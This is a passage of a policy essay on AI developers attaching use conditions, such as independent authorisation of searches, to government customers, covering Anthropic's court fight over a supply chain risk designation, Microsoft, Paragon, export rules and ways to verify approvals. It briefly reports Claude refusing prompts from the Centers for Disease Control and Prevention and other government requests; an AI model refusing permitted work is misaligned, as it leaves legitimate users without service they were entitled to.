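3. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and on more than one occasion Claude has refused tasks that government users requested.
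4. The department could therefore reasonably conclude that Claude might fail to perform as needed, and that this was a risk the statute covers.

According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

Anthropic answered that it had no remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". Lin had concluded the opposite because the department controls which new versions it installs. She seems right that the risk is not urgent, since officials can test a new version before installing it. But an army that rejects every new version would soon be using an outdated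 model, so the majority's worry about depending on Anthropic over several years is reasonable.

The two incidents behind that worry were minor. In one, the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a problem Anthropic had helped to fix. The other was a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad, which the majority said had left the department unsure whether Claude would perform. Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the department, before any punishment, that Anthropic did not object to that use. Still, the majority needed only a risk of refusal, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to refuse some things.

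The majority was also more willing to defer to officials on national security. Like § 3252, section 4713 requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The majority accepted that Hegseth wanted "a clean break" and that he did not have to examine every contractor's use of Claude. It also held that urgency justified designating Anthropic before hearing from it. The department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. In the majority's view, this later exchange made up for any mistake about notice.

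### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen Henderson disagreed about what "manipulate" means. At the hearing in May, she had said that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). In her dissent, she argued that the statute requires maliciousness. Because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, she read it as the same kind of act, one that is intentionally subversive and carried out by deception. She thought the law's history supported this reading, and she concluded that Congress did not mean to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

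CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an article from a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, quotes her on how the majority's reading would affect other companies. Under that reading, a contractor "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions" the department considers unreasonable would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands" or risk being designated too. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary reverses her position by saying she argued that Anthropic did fall within the statute's definition.

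The wording gives the majority some support, because Congress attached "maliciously" to only one verb in the list and extracting data need not be malicious. But if "manipulate" just means "control", the word covers most of what a software company does to its own product. A vendor that switches off an account for non-payment would also be denying a function, and it seems unlikely that Congress meant to cover that in a law about supply chain threats. Henderson's reading therefore seems better, though the majority could answer that an agency must still show that the exclusion is necessary for national security.

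### Why the courts disagreed about free speech

The two courts disagreed in large part because they applied different statutes. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in § 3252. But the difference in statutes doesn't explain why the courts disagreed on the First Amendment, since both asked whether Anthropic's public statements had caused the punishment.

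Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's answer. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the department gave it a contract in 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei's January essay. Officials acted only when he refused their contract term. The majority therefore viewed the conflict as a contract dispute, despite what it called "pungent statements" in Hegseth's post. Henderson did not rule on free speech because she had already found that the statute did not authorise the exclusion.

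But the US District Court for the Northern District of California, looking at the same months, noted that Anthropic's limits had been in place for two years and that nobody had called the company untrustworthy until the dispute reached the newspapers. Hegseth denounced its "sanctimonious rhetoric", and he and the president announced the punishment on social media before officials had made the formal findings. Lin was also reviewing two measures that the D.C. Circuit was not, the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Both went far beyond protecting military systems, which made them look more like punishment.

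Hegseth's ultimatum of 24 February is better evidence for the majority than the timing or Michael's memorandum. He threatened the designation only if Anthropic did not sign, which suggests that signing would have prevented it. The timing can't settle the matter, because Amodei both refused the contract and publicly criticised the government in his statement of 26 February. Michael's memorandum doesn't settle it either, because he complained about both Anthropic's contract terms and its conduct in the press.

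But the ultimatum also makes the security rationale harder to believe. If officials feared that Anthropic would secretly alter future models, its signature on a contract would not have protected them. Lin noted that the government's own lawyers said this risk existed whatever the contract allowed. Most likely, the department dropped Anthropic because of the refusal, and anger at the public criticism made the penalty much larger than it needed to be to drop the company.

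### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider a decision by three of its judges (a rehearing en banc). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, when Congress's own words suggest lawmakers were worried about other threats.

The court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases is a small sample, and this one leaves out the petitions the court turned down. The exclusion stays in force in the meantime. The government's appeal against Lin's temporary order of March was also awaiting the D.C. Circuit's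 decision when she ruled in August.

### The threat to compel supply

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act. Lawfare reported that by that Friday the administration had apparently dropped the threat in favour of the designation and the ban. So no court has decided whether the act could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude without its two limits.

Anthropic could have argued that the act lets the government get an existing product before other customers, but does not let it order a different one. The department could fairly have replied that Anthropic's limits on Claude were contract terms, so it wanted the same model with two sentences removed from the contract. Anthropic's argument would be much stronger if the government asked it to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks.

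Lin treated the threat as evidence against the government, because invoking the act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, yet days later Hegseth called it a danger. An official could sincerely believe both if he needed the model but distrusted its maker. It is harder to explain why he would keep using the model for up to six months, as Hegseth's announcement allowed.

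A developer that objects to a particular use would be worse off being compelled to support it than being excluded from government work. Anthropic lost its Pentagon business but did not have to take part in what it objected to. A company under a valid compulsory order could not lawfully refuse, and a condition requiring independent authorisation would be useless if the order overrode it.

### What the refusal cost

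Anthropic's clearest loss is the July 2025 agreement. The department cancelled its contracts with the company, according to the Clearinghouse, but may already have paid some of the $200 million.

Anthropic told Lin's court that it could lose far more:

| Effect | Anthropic's evidence |
|---|---|
| Revenue from defence contractors and other customers tied to the department | Would fall by 50–100% if the measures stood |
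| Total revenue in 2026 | Would fall by "multiple billions of dollars" |
| Business customers | More than 100 asked about the measures, many of them worried about working with Anthropic |
| Work for other agencies | One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project |

The first two rows are forecasts that Anthropic made while asking for an injunction, so it had a reason to stress the worst case. The forecasts were also based on all the measures staying in place, but Lin blocked most of them after four weeks. The government's lawyers pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic's revenue was growing. Lin gave the reports little weight because her order was protecting the company by then. The growth is still some evidence that Anthropic could survive losing the Pentagon alone, since the D.C. Circuit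 had left that exclusion in place.

Rivals took over the classified work. OpenAI signed an agreement on the day of the ban, and seven companies had agreements by May. Other contractors also suffered. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had ended contracts, frozen partnerships and begun to rebuild products that contained Claude.

Anthropic kept its two limits, and some agencies kept working with it. In April the company briefed senior officials on its new model, Mythos, and offered it for defensive cybersecurity work. According to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency had begun using the model. The agency is part of the Department of War, which had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat a few weeks earlier.

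The refusal also won Anthropic unusually broad support. Fifteen outside briefs backed the company at the D.C. Circuit, including ones from retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Thayer filed the only one supporting the department. A smaller developer might attract less help, and would find it much harder to pay for a year of litigation in two courts.

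### What it means for an authorisation condition

Anthropic had asked for fixed prohibitions, so neither court considered a term that would allow a use once a judge approved it. Under such a term, officials would have gone to a court or commissioner, which would have answered Michael's complaint about having to call Anthropic for permission. His complaint about terms stricter than the law would have remained, because such a term matters most where the law requires no outside approval.

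Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the condition could count as manipulation. A developer might train a model to ask for a warrant number before it profiles anyone. If a federal agency has no warrant because the law doesn't require one, the model would deny the agency a function, and the developer's aim of protecting privacy would make no difference. The risk is less clear if the condition appears only in the contract. The majority stressed the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude, but Henderson thought the majority's reasoning applied to any contractor able to enforce its terms. The model clause's right to suspend access would let an agency argue that the developer has that ability.

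Other federal agency heads can also use Section 4713, so the ruling matters beyond the Pentagon. An agency head would still have to find that excluding the supplier was necessary for national security. That would be difficult if the disputed tool only sorted documents in fraud cases, and easier if it analysed foreign intelligence. City police can't use either statute, and would usually respond to a condition they dislike by buying from someone else.

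Both courts accept that the government may stop buying from a developer whose terms it rejects. Lin wrote that the department is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her March order did not require it to use Claude. A developer that insists on an authorisation condition will therefore probably lose the contract if the agency won't accept it. The legal dispute is about further penalties, and there the government's concession about Hegseth's order helps developers. An agency may be able to bar a supplier from its own work and from its contractors' work for it, but it can't order those contractors to stop using the supplier for everything else.

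A developer would also have to decide how publicly to refuse. Anthropic won its free speech claim before Lin because it had argued its case publicly, and a company that declined quietly would have had much less protected speech to rely on. But the publicity seems to have angered officials, and it did not help Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

Putting the condition in the first contract would not be enough either. The department accepted Anthropic's limits for two years before demanding their removal. If a developer wants its condition to survive such a change, the contract should also cover what happens when the agency changes its mind, including how long the agency may keep using the model and whether the condition still applies during that time.

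## May a developer judge a foreign state's courts?

Anthropic's dispute was with its own government, which it could sue in American courts. Most of the world's police forces answer to other governments. If an American developer required all of them to get independent authorisation, its staff would have to decide whether an Italian prosecutor or a senior Indian civil servant counts as independent.

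The sovereignty objection is that a foreign company has no standing to judge a state's institutions and will judge them by its home country's standards. A state whose institutions are judged inadequate could also lose a tool its public services depend on.

China's government stated in its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 that suppliers should respect other countries' sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws when providing them with AI products and services". On that view, if the law lets Force B's chief authorise use, a supplier should accept the chief's signature. China has an interest in this principle because its companies sell surveillance equipment to governments that might fail a stricter test. But democracies have taken a similar position. Sophie in 't Veld, who drafted the European Parliament's report on Pegasus, said in *Spied on by governments with Israeli spyware*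 (Rijtano, 2026) that EU governments had refused to cooperate with the inquiry and treated the use of spyware as their own prerogative. India's Supreme Court did not require a judge's order for phone taps in 1996, so a developer that insisted on one there would be demanding more than the court did.

Abeba Birhane, an Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist, makes the complaint about foreign standards in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), arguing that imported AI reflects the values and interests of its Western makers and leaves Africa dependent on their software. She also criticises surveillance, and her argument is as much an objection to buying the model at all as to the conditions attached to it.

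The fear of being cut off has some basis. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services for about a week to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. No Indian authority had ordered the suspension, and Nayara went to the Delhi High Court and complained of "corporate overreach". Nayara is a private company, but it supplies thousands of filling stations.

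### What a foreign company may ask

No state has a legal right to a particular supplier. International law forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide, but in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986) the International Court of Justice held that even a US trade embargo did not break that rule. A company's refusal to sell is even further from breaking it. Still, a country whose police rely on one company's software may have a fair grievance if that company refuses to supply it.

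The standard isn't uniquely American either. When the UN Human Rights Committee told Italy that judges must take part in authorising surveillance, it was interpreting a treaty that more than 170 states have joined, including India. An authorisation condition also lets each state choose the form of the outside check. But the condition would still override Force B's legislature, so this reply only partly answers the objection.

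European data protection law already makes companies judge foreign surveillance law. In *Schrems II* (2020), the EU's Court of Justice struck down an arrangement for sending personal data to the US, partly because Europeans had no effective way to challenge American surveillance before an independent body. It also told companies that rely on standard contracts to check whether the destination country's law protects the data adequately. Under regulators' guidance, that check includes whether surveillance there has independent oversight. A German firm that sends customer data to a call centre in India may therefore have to assess Indian interception law first. However, legislators imposed that duty and courts can correct how companies carry it out, whereas an AI developer would be giving itself the task.

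### What export law requires

Exporters of surveillance tools must also pay attention to who is buying. The EU's 2021 regulation on dual-use items, meaning items with both civilian and military uses, requires a licence to export listed products such as equipment for intercepting mobile phones. For unlisted surveillance products, it works like this:

1. If the exporter's government warns it that a buyer may use the product for internal repression or serious human rights violations, the exporter needs a licence.
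2. If the exporter's own checks reveal such an intended use, it must tell the authorities.
3. The authorities then decide whether it needs a licence.

The rule covers products "specially designed" for covert surveillance, so it probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model, though it might cover a tool that an integrator builds on that model to search intercepted messages. Sales within the EU don't count as exports, so a French developer could supply the Polish police without taking any of these steps.

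Since October 2020, the US Commerce Department has weighed human rights risks when reviewing almost any application for an export licence. It can also put a foreign organisation on its Entity List, after which sellers need a licence that the department often refuses. In 2019 it listed Chinese companies including Hikvision and SenseTime over repression in Xinjiang, and in 2021 it listed NSO Group, the maker of Pegasus. But US officials have traditionally treated online access to software as a service, not an export, so the department may never learn of a foreign police force that sends prompts to a model in an American data centre.

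Neither system makes a licence depend on a judge approving each search, although the State Department's voluntary guidance treats missing judicial oversight as a warning sign. In both systems, a government makes the final decision and answers for it to the other state. Export law is therefore a good precedent for asking who the buyer is, but a weaker one for letting the seller decide whether the buyer's courts are good enough.

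### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In May 2025 Microsoft said it had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to harm people in Gaza. On 6 August The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, gathered through mass surveillance, on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft (2025) announced a second review on 15 August, and on 25 September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft was "not a government or a country" but a company that decides what to offer its customers.

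Microsoft could apply its standard terms without judging Israel's institutions, because the terms bar mass surveillance of civilians whoever has approved it. Microsoft says it applies that principle in every country. It also kept most of its relationship with Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists software, cloud services and AI translation among the products and services the company still supplies to the ministry. Microsoft says it gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services was within the terms, and that it is now tightening the checks it makes before signing national security contracts.

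An authorisation condition would have been harder to apply if an Israeli judge had approved the recordings. The best reason to let a state choose its own approver is that the state answers to the people it governs, but Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank can't vote in Israeli elections. A developer could reasonably give the judge's approval less weight there than it would for surveillance of Israelis, but that would require the kind of political judgement that Microsoft avoided.

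The withdrawal probably didn't end the surveillance. According to Guardian reporting reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the August article, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's questions.

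### Paragon and Italy

Paragon, an Israeli spyware company, assessed its customers' countries. According to *Relazione sull'utilizzo dello spyware «Graphite» da parte dei servizi di informazione* (2025), a report by COPASIR, the Italian parliament's intelligence committee, Paragon sells only to public bodies in states that can guarantee human rights and civil liberties. Paragon accepted Italy as a customer, and its contracts with the country's foreign and domestic intelligence agencies barred them from using its Graphite spyware against journalists and human rights activists.

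In January 2025 WhatsApp warned the users of seven Italian numbers that spyware might have infected their phones. They included Francesco Cancellato, who edits the news site Fanpage. The committee found that the agencies had lawfully spied on two others of them, Luca Casarini and Giuseppe Caccia, the founders of a group that rescues migrants at sea. It heard that this did not breach the contract, because the agencies had targeted the two men over possible links to irregular immigration and not as human rights activists. On that reading, the ban does little to protect activists whom a government suspects of wrongdoing.

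Requiring independent authorisation would have blocked one use of Graphite and might have blocked another. To copy messages already stored on a phone, the agencies needed approval from the prime minister or a delegated member of the government, who aren't independent. To intercept live messages, they needed approval from the chief prosecutor at Rome's appeal court. This second use is a close call, because Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary and ministers can't instruct them, but they aren't a court. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that Estonian prosecutors weren't independent enough to approve police access to phone records, since they also ran the investigations. The Rome prosecutor doesn't run intelligence operations, and an Israeli company would have had to decide whether that difference was enough.

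The agencies and Paragon agreed to suspend Graphite on 14 February 2025. In June, Paragon said it had ended the contracts because Italy refused its offer to determine whether anyone had used Graphite against Cancellato. But Il Sole 24 Ore's *Paragon, contract with Italy terminated over cancelled case* cites intelligence sources who said that both sides had signed a termination document on 12 April, and that Paragon had not broken off the relationship over any misconduct. Decode39's *Paragon dispute spurs Italy’s intel committee to declassify spyware hearing* quotes the agencies' description of the proposed check as "invasive, unverifiable in terms of scope, results and methodology". They also said that admitting a private foreign company to their systems would have damaged their standing with other countries' services, though secrecy that protects sources can also hide abuse.

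The committee examined the spyware's records itself and concluded that the Italian agencies had not used it to target Cancellato. Citizen Lab's *Italian Prosecutors Confirm Journalist Was Hacked with Paragon Spyware* (2026) reports that prosecutors have since confirmed the hack. Both findings can be true, because Paragon also let foreign customers target Italian numbers. Nobody has publicly established who hacked him.

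Paragon's conduct weakens its claim to judge states. Ten days after criticising Italy, it referred questions about the surveillance of journalists to the Italian government as "the sovereign authority of the country", according to LaPresse (2025). It also offered to cooperate with investigations. A year later, Violante (2026) reported in *Spyware Graphite, Paragon non risponde alla magistratura italiana* that Paragon had not answered the requests Italian magistrates sent through Israel.

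### The prosecutor's email account

In February 2025 President Trump ordered sanctions against the International Criminal Court, whose judges had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May the Associated Press reported, citing court staff, that Microsoft had cancelled the email account of the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan. heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied the company had ever stopped its services to the court. Both statements could be accurate, since Khan could have lost his account while the court kept its service. Techzine describes Microsoft as staying in touch with the court while "disconnecting" Khan. Who switched off the account is still in dispute.

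In October 2025 it emerged that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. Nieuws.nl's *ICC bereidt zich voor op meer sancties VS, gestopt met Microsoft* (2026) reported in September that the court had stopped using Microsoft's software in case of further sanctions, while Vedomosti's *Microsoft отказался от сотрудничества с МУС из-за ограничений США* (2026) reported that Microsoft had ended the relationship. More sanctions followed in October, aimed at the court's information technology, according to Demokraatti's *Tutkijat* (2026). Using a European supplier did not fully protect the court either. CNews' *Америка бьет по Европе. ИТ-компании рвут связи с Международным уголовным судом* (2026) reports that ProcoliX, a Dutch cloud company, also dropped the court for fear of the sanctions.

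Budde wrote in an Australian outlet that the loss of Khan's account showed "just how easily U.S. power can reach across borders". Benjamin Thorne, a scholar interviewed in *US sanctions* (Anderson, 2026), thinks the US government may see its treatment of the court as a trial run for doing the same to other institutions.

Nobody at Microsoft had judged the court's independence, and the pressure came from the US government. It can put the same pressure on any American supplier, with or without an authorisation condition. But a condition would add a contractual right to suspend access, and officials in Washington could press the developer to use it against a state they wanted to punish. To reassure European customers, Microsoft promised in April 2025 to contest any order to halt its European cloud (Chan, 2025, *Microsoft says it will ‘vigorously’ contest any government orders*). In November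 it agreed with the German company SAP that SAP would keep services running for some government clients in an emergency. The model clause also offers some reassurance, because unless a breach is deliberate or repeated, the developer may suspend only the searches that need approval.

### Three ways to grade a country

The simplest method to apply is a list of approved countries, but a list gives one answer for a whole state, and Britain would need different answers for hacking phones and scanning faces. Commercial pressure would also distort the list. A developer would lose little revenue by leaving out a small country but could lose a huge market by leaving out India, so it might end up approving countries according to the size of their markets.

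If a developer uses an outside index to judge states, its sales department doesn't make the decision. Microsoft cited Freedom House's ratings when explaining its refusal to put facial recognition on a capital city's cameras. But Freedom House rates political rights and civil liberties in general. It classed Spain, Poland and Greece as "Free" throughout their spyware scandals, so a developer relying on its ratings would have approved all three. Some governments would also reject a score from an American organisation that for years got most of its money from the US government.

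A panel of outside judges and lawyers could examine the particular power, hear from the government concerned, and include people who know its courts. It would handle an example like the Italian prosecutor better than a list or an index would. But the developer would choose and pay the members, and they might never see the secret rules that matter most. If several developers shared a panel, it would be harder for any one of them to pressure, but a single bad decision would shut a country out of several models.

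A developer can avoid grading whole countries by asking each agency to show that its approver meets the model clause's test of independence. This is a narrower question, which the agency can answer by citing its own statutes. Someone at the company must still decide whether the answer is good enough. The panel would be most useful in disputed cases, where the agency would have a right to be heard.

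### Whether a refused state can buy elsewhere

If a government can easily buy the same tool from China, an American developer's condition achieves little. Research on facial recognition gives this argument some support. Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019) found AI surveillance in use in at least 75 of 176 countries. Chinese companies supplied 63 countries and American companies 32. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy such technology from China, especially in years of unrest. It found no such pattern in AI bought from the US. Force C's government fits the pattern for Chinese sales if it is an autocracy facing large protests.

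Neither study shows that a government bought from China because a Western company had refused it. Both record which deals took place, and some of the buyers may never have approached an American firm. Chinese suppliers also sell cameras, networks and installation, sometimes with loans, none of which a government needs in order to use a language model.

For language models, the easier substitute is to download an open-weight model. Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding such a model controls it without depending on a vendor's policy. He goes too far in treating open-weight models as equal to the leading closed ones. The best open-weight models, mostly Chinese, are still some months behind, but a government doesn't need the best model to profile marchers.

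Governments are also paying for their own models. A state-funded institute in Abu Dhabi released the weights of its Falcon model in 2023, and Swiss public universities released Apertus in 2025. India's government chose the start-up Sarvam in April 2025 to build a national model. These programmes have other aims, such as serving local languages and industry, but they give states an alternative if they come to object to a foreign developer's terms.

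How quickly a customer can leave depends on what it has bought. The Israeli unit apparently moved its recordings in days, while the ICC took most of a year to replace its office software. A condition is therefore likely to have more influence over a force that has built a model into its case files and daily routines than over one that wants a single search. The first force would also have the stronger complaint about sovereignty, because it would struggle to replace the model, while a state that can switch suppliers in a week loses very little of its freedom to decide.

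### Applying the test at home

AI companies' terms already treat people differently by nationality. The ban on mass surveillance in Anthropic's Pentagon terms covers only Americans, and Privacy International complains that such companies treat everyone else as "acceptable collateral". A developer that required foreign police, but not American agencies, to have independent authorisation would have the opposite bias, because it would protect Kenyans from the Kenyan police but leave Americans subject to whatever US law allows.

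A developer might argue that it knows its own country's courts and that people there can vote and sue. That would justify checking an unfamiliar foreign customer more carefully, but not applying a different rule, because American agencies that buy location data without asking a judge would also fail the test that Force B fails.

Fear of punishment is a more honest reason to start abroad. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a developer that imposes the condition on a federal agency risks a supply chain designation, and few foreign governments could do it comparable harm. But a developer that gives this reason concedes the critics' point that it judges only the states that can't hurt it. It could at least hold American city police, who can't designate it, to the same condition as foreign forces. It would then have to admit openly that it had exempted federal agencies because they could punish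 it.

If a developer applied the condition everywhere, it would bind British police and American federal agencies as much as Forces B and C, so it would be much harder to describe as one country imposing its standards on others.

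## Can a developer check customers and enforce the condition?

A developer that applied the condition everywhere would need a way to tell which customers kept to it. It could check who a customer is before granting access, demand proof that an independent body approved each search, monitor how the customer uses the model, and end access if the customer breaks the terms. All of this requires information that police forces and intelligence agencies usually do not share.

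### What banks check

Banks have decades of practice at checking customers, because governments require them to look out for criminals' money. Under international standards, a bank must:

1. confirm the customer's identity from reliable documents
2. find out who ultimately owns or controls a company that wants an account
3. understand what the account is for
4. keep watching the account, and report suspicious payments to the authorities

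A developer could copy the first three fairly easily. The fourth works for banks because every payment passes through their systems, but a developer may never see how a customer uses its model. Banks also report their suspicions to the state, so a developer whose customer is the state has to report to someone else, such as an independent commissioner or a parliamentary committee.

American banks don't have to ask who owns a government agency, since the answer is obvious. An authorisation condition would therefore apply to the customers that banks examine least. Banks' paperwork in general isn't an encouraging precedent either, because a lot of dirty money evidently gets through. The UN's drugs and crime office estimated in 2011 that authorities seized less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system, though this figure doesn't measure how many criminals the checks deterred.

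### What AI developers check

AI developers mostly check identity, and only sometimes. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for "a few use cases". An individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who signs up for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. The list doesn't include who owns the organisation or what it wants the model for. OpenAI occasionally asks ordinary users for a copy of their ID, according to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

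OpenAI asks for more from companies that want its most capable models for cybersecurity work. Its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, requires them to state whether they are a government entity or are working directly for one. Individuals who want this access go through an identity check. Since 1 September 2026, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, they have also had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey, which makes an account harder to steal.

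OpenAI's terms for this programme are a useful model for an authorisation condition. Giving false information on the form is a material breach of contract. OpenAI approves particular accounts and users for particular uses, so it can cut off one use without closing the customer's other accounts. Government customers may do only "lawful, authorized defensive cybersecurity work" that supports an approved mission. But the terms don't specify who must authorise the work, and OpenAI depends largely on the applicant's description of it. OpenAI says on the form that it doesn't expect these measures to prevent all misuse.

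In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, at very short notice, to bar all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, and that the company had to switch both models off for every customer to comply. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) says this was because it is difficult to restrict use by nationality alone. A developer can recognise a police force more easily than a person's nationality, because the force has a public address and an official email domain, but a consultant who works for the police looks like any other consultant.

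### What governments require of chip and cloud companies

The US government has taken these checks furthest for advanced chips, because it wants to limit Chinese companies' use of them. A January rule in the Federal Register (2026) allows some chip exports to China only if the recipient uses "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. If the recipient rents out computing power, the licence applicant must also confirm that models trained on the chips won't go to undisclosed users without official permission, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

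Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export control office, issued a rule to stop them from getting round existing restrictions in this way (BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November). The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that:

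- the chips will go into a data centre that serves companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo
- the data centre will give those companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly what 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide

Linked data centres count as one. Data centres that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

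A cloud company therefore has to know which corporate group a large customer belongs to. In May, BIS (2026) had already applied the same test of the ultimate parent company in guidance on chip sales. These rules are good evidence that a supplier can identify a customer's parent company when the law requires it.

They would not affect the three police forces. The remote-access rule doesn't depend on whether a court approved what the customer is doing, and its threshold is far above what a police force needs, since one or two servers with eight such chips each can run a strong open-weight model. The same rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights, which the government had already stopped enforcing.

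### Proving that somebody approved the search

With checks of this kind, a developer could confirm that Force B is a real police force and find out who runs it, but not whether a judge approved last night's search. The developer needs proof of that approval from the force, the court or an auditor.

| Proof | What the developer learns | Cost | How a dishonest force could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed statement | An officer says that an independent body approved the search | Almost none | Lie |
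| Case number | Which body supposedly approved it, and when | Low | Invent a number or reuse an old one |
| Token issued by the court | A recognised body approved this type of search until a set date | High, because courts would need new software | Attach a genuine token to a different search |
| Later audit by an oversight body | Whether the auditor found unapproved searches | Moderate, mostly for staff with security clearances | Keep searches out of the log |

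A signed statement reveals no secrets, and it can deter lying because an officer who signs a false one may be risking his job. If he also has to name the approving body, the statement exposes honest mistakes. Force B's officer, for example, would name his own chief, and the developer would see that the approval wasn't independent. But a statement gives little protection if the officer's superiors want the search and are happy for him to lie.

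The model clause requires a case number. The developer usually couldn't look it up, because courts tend to keep surveillance orders secret, but an auditor could check it later. However, a list of case numbers and dates shows how many secret investigations an agency has opened and when. A court in the developer's country could order the developer to hand over the list, so a French intelligence agency that used an American model would leave a record of its warrants that American prosecutors could obtain. The agency could avoid this by giving the developer a random code for each approval, and giving only the auditor the list that matches codes to case numbers.

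A court token would be much harder to fake. It could work like this:

1. The court creates a pair of digital keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives the developer the public key.
2. When a judge approves a search, the court's software writes a short file containing the agency's name, the type of search and an expiry date, but not the suspect's name. It signs the file with the private key.
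3. The police attach the file to each request they send to the model.
4. Software that sits in front of the model checks the signature with the public key. It lets the request through only if the signature is genuine and the file hasn't expired.

Nobody can forge the signature without the private key. The check would work even on a classified network, where the developer sees nothing, as long as the agency can't alter the software that performs it. The main obstacle is that courts have no duty to run software for AI companies. A similar system exists for phone companies. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, publishes a common format for sending them warrant details electronically. But phone companies receive warrants because the law gives them a part in carrying out the surveillance.

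A token proves only that a judge approved something, so Force A could get one to search for a bomber and then use it to profile marchers. To prevent this, the court could add a digital fingerprint of the approved data, which is a short code that software calculates from a file and that changes if the file does. The software would then reject any other footage. But the police would need a new token whenever they added a recording, and they could still ask unapproved questions about the approved footage. The court would also have to fingerprint whole files rather than phone numbers, because a computer can quickly fingerprint every ten-digit number until it finds a match.

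An audit protects secrets best, since the developer needs to know only whether the auditor found breaches. But random checks are much better at finding repeated abuses than isolated ones. Suppose a police force runs 10,000 searches a year. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one unapproved search if 5% of all searches lack approval, but only a 0.6% chance if just one does, even if that search profiled 10,000 marchers. So an auditor should check all the largest searches and sample the rest.

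Logs can be revealing even if officers fill them in carelessly. In November 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation reported on more than 12 million logged searches of Flock's licence plate network. It identified hundreds of protest-related searches by more than 50 agencies, partly from the reasons officers had typed in. Searches logged only as "investigation" would have been harder to spot.

Force A could provide any of these proofs if its court were willing to issue tokens. Force B has no court to issue tokens, but a panel of retired judges could hold a signing key just as well. Force C has no approving body and may have no oversight body to audit it. It would have to admit an outside auditor, and Italy's intelligence agencies refused something similar when Paragon offered to check their use of its spyware. If Force C is prepared to lie, only the token would stop it in advance.

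For an ordinary police force, a case number with a yearly audit seems the best trade-off. Tokens are worth the trouble for searches as large as the protest search, because an audit a year later would come too late to help anyone.

### What the developer can see during use

The police have to attach proof only to certain kinds of search, so someone must identify those searches. In its own cloud, a developer can look for them with a classifier, a program that scores each request for signs of forbidden use. Suppose a force sends a million requests a year, of which 1,000 profile people. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 requests correctly and about 10,000 wrongly. Staff would have to read nearly 11,000 police requests, many about real suspects, and they still wouldn't know which of the 900 profiles a judge had approved.

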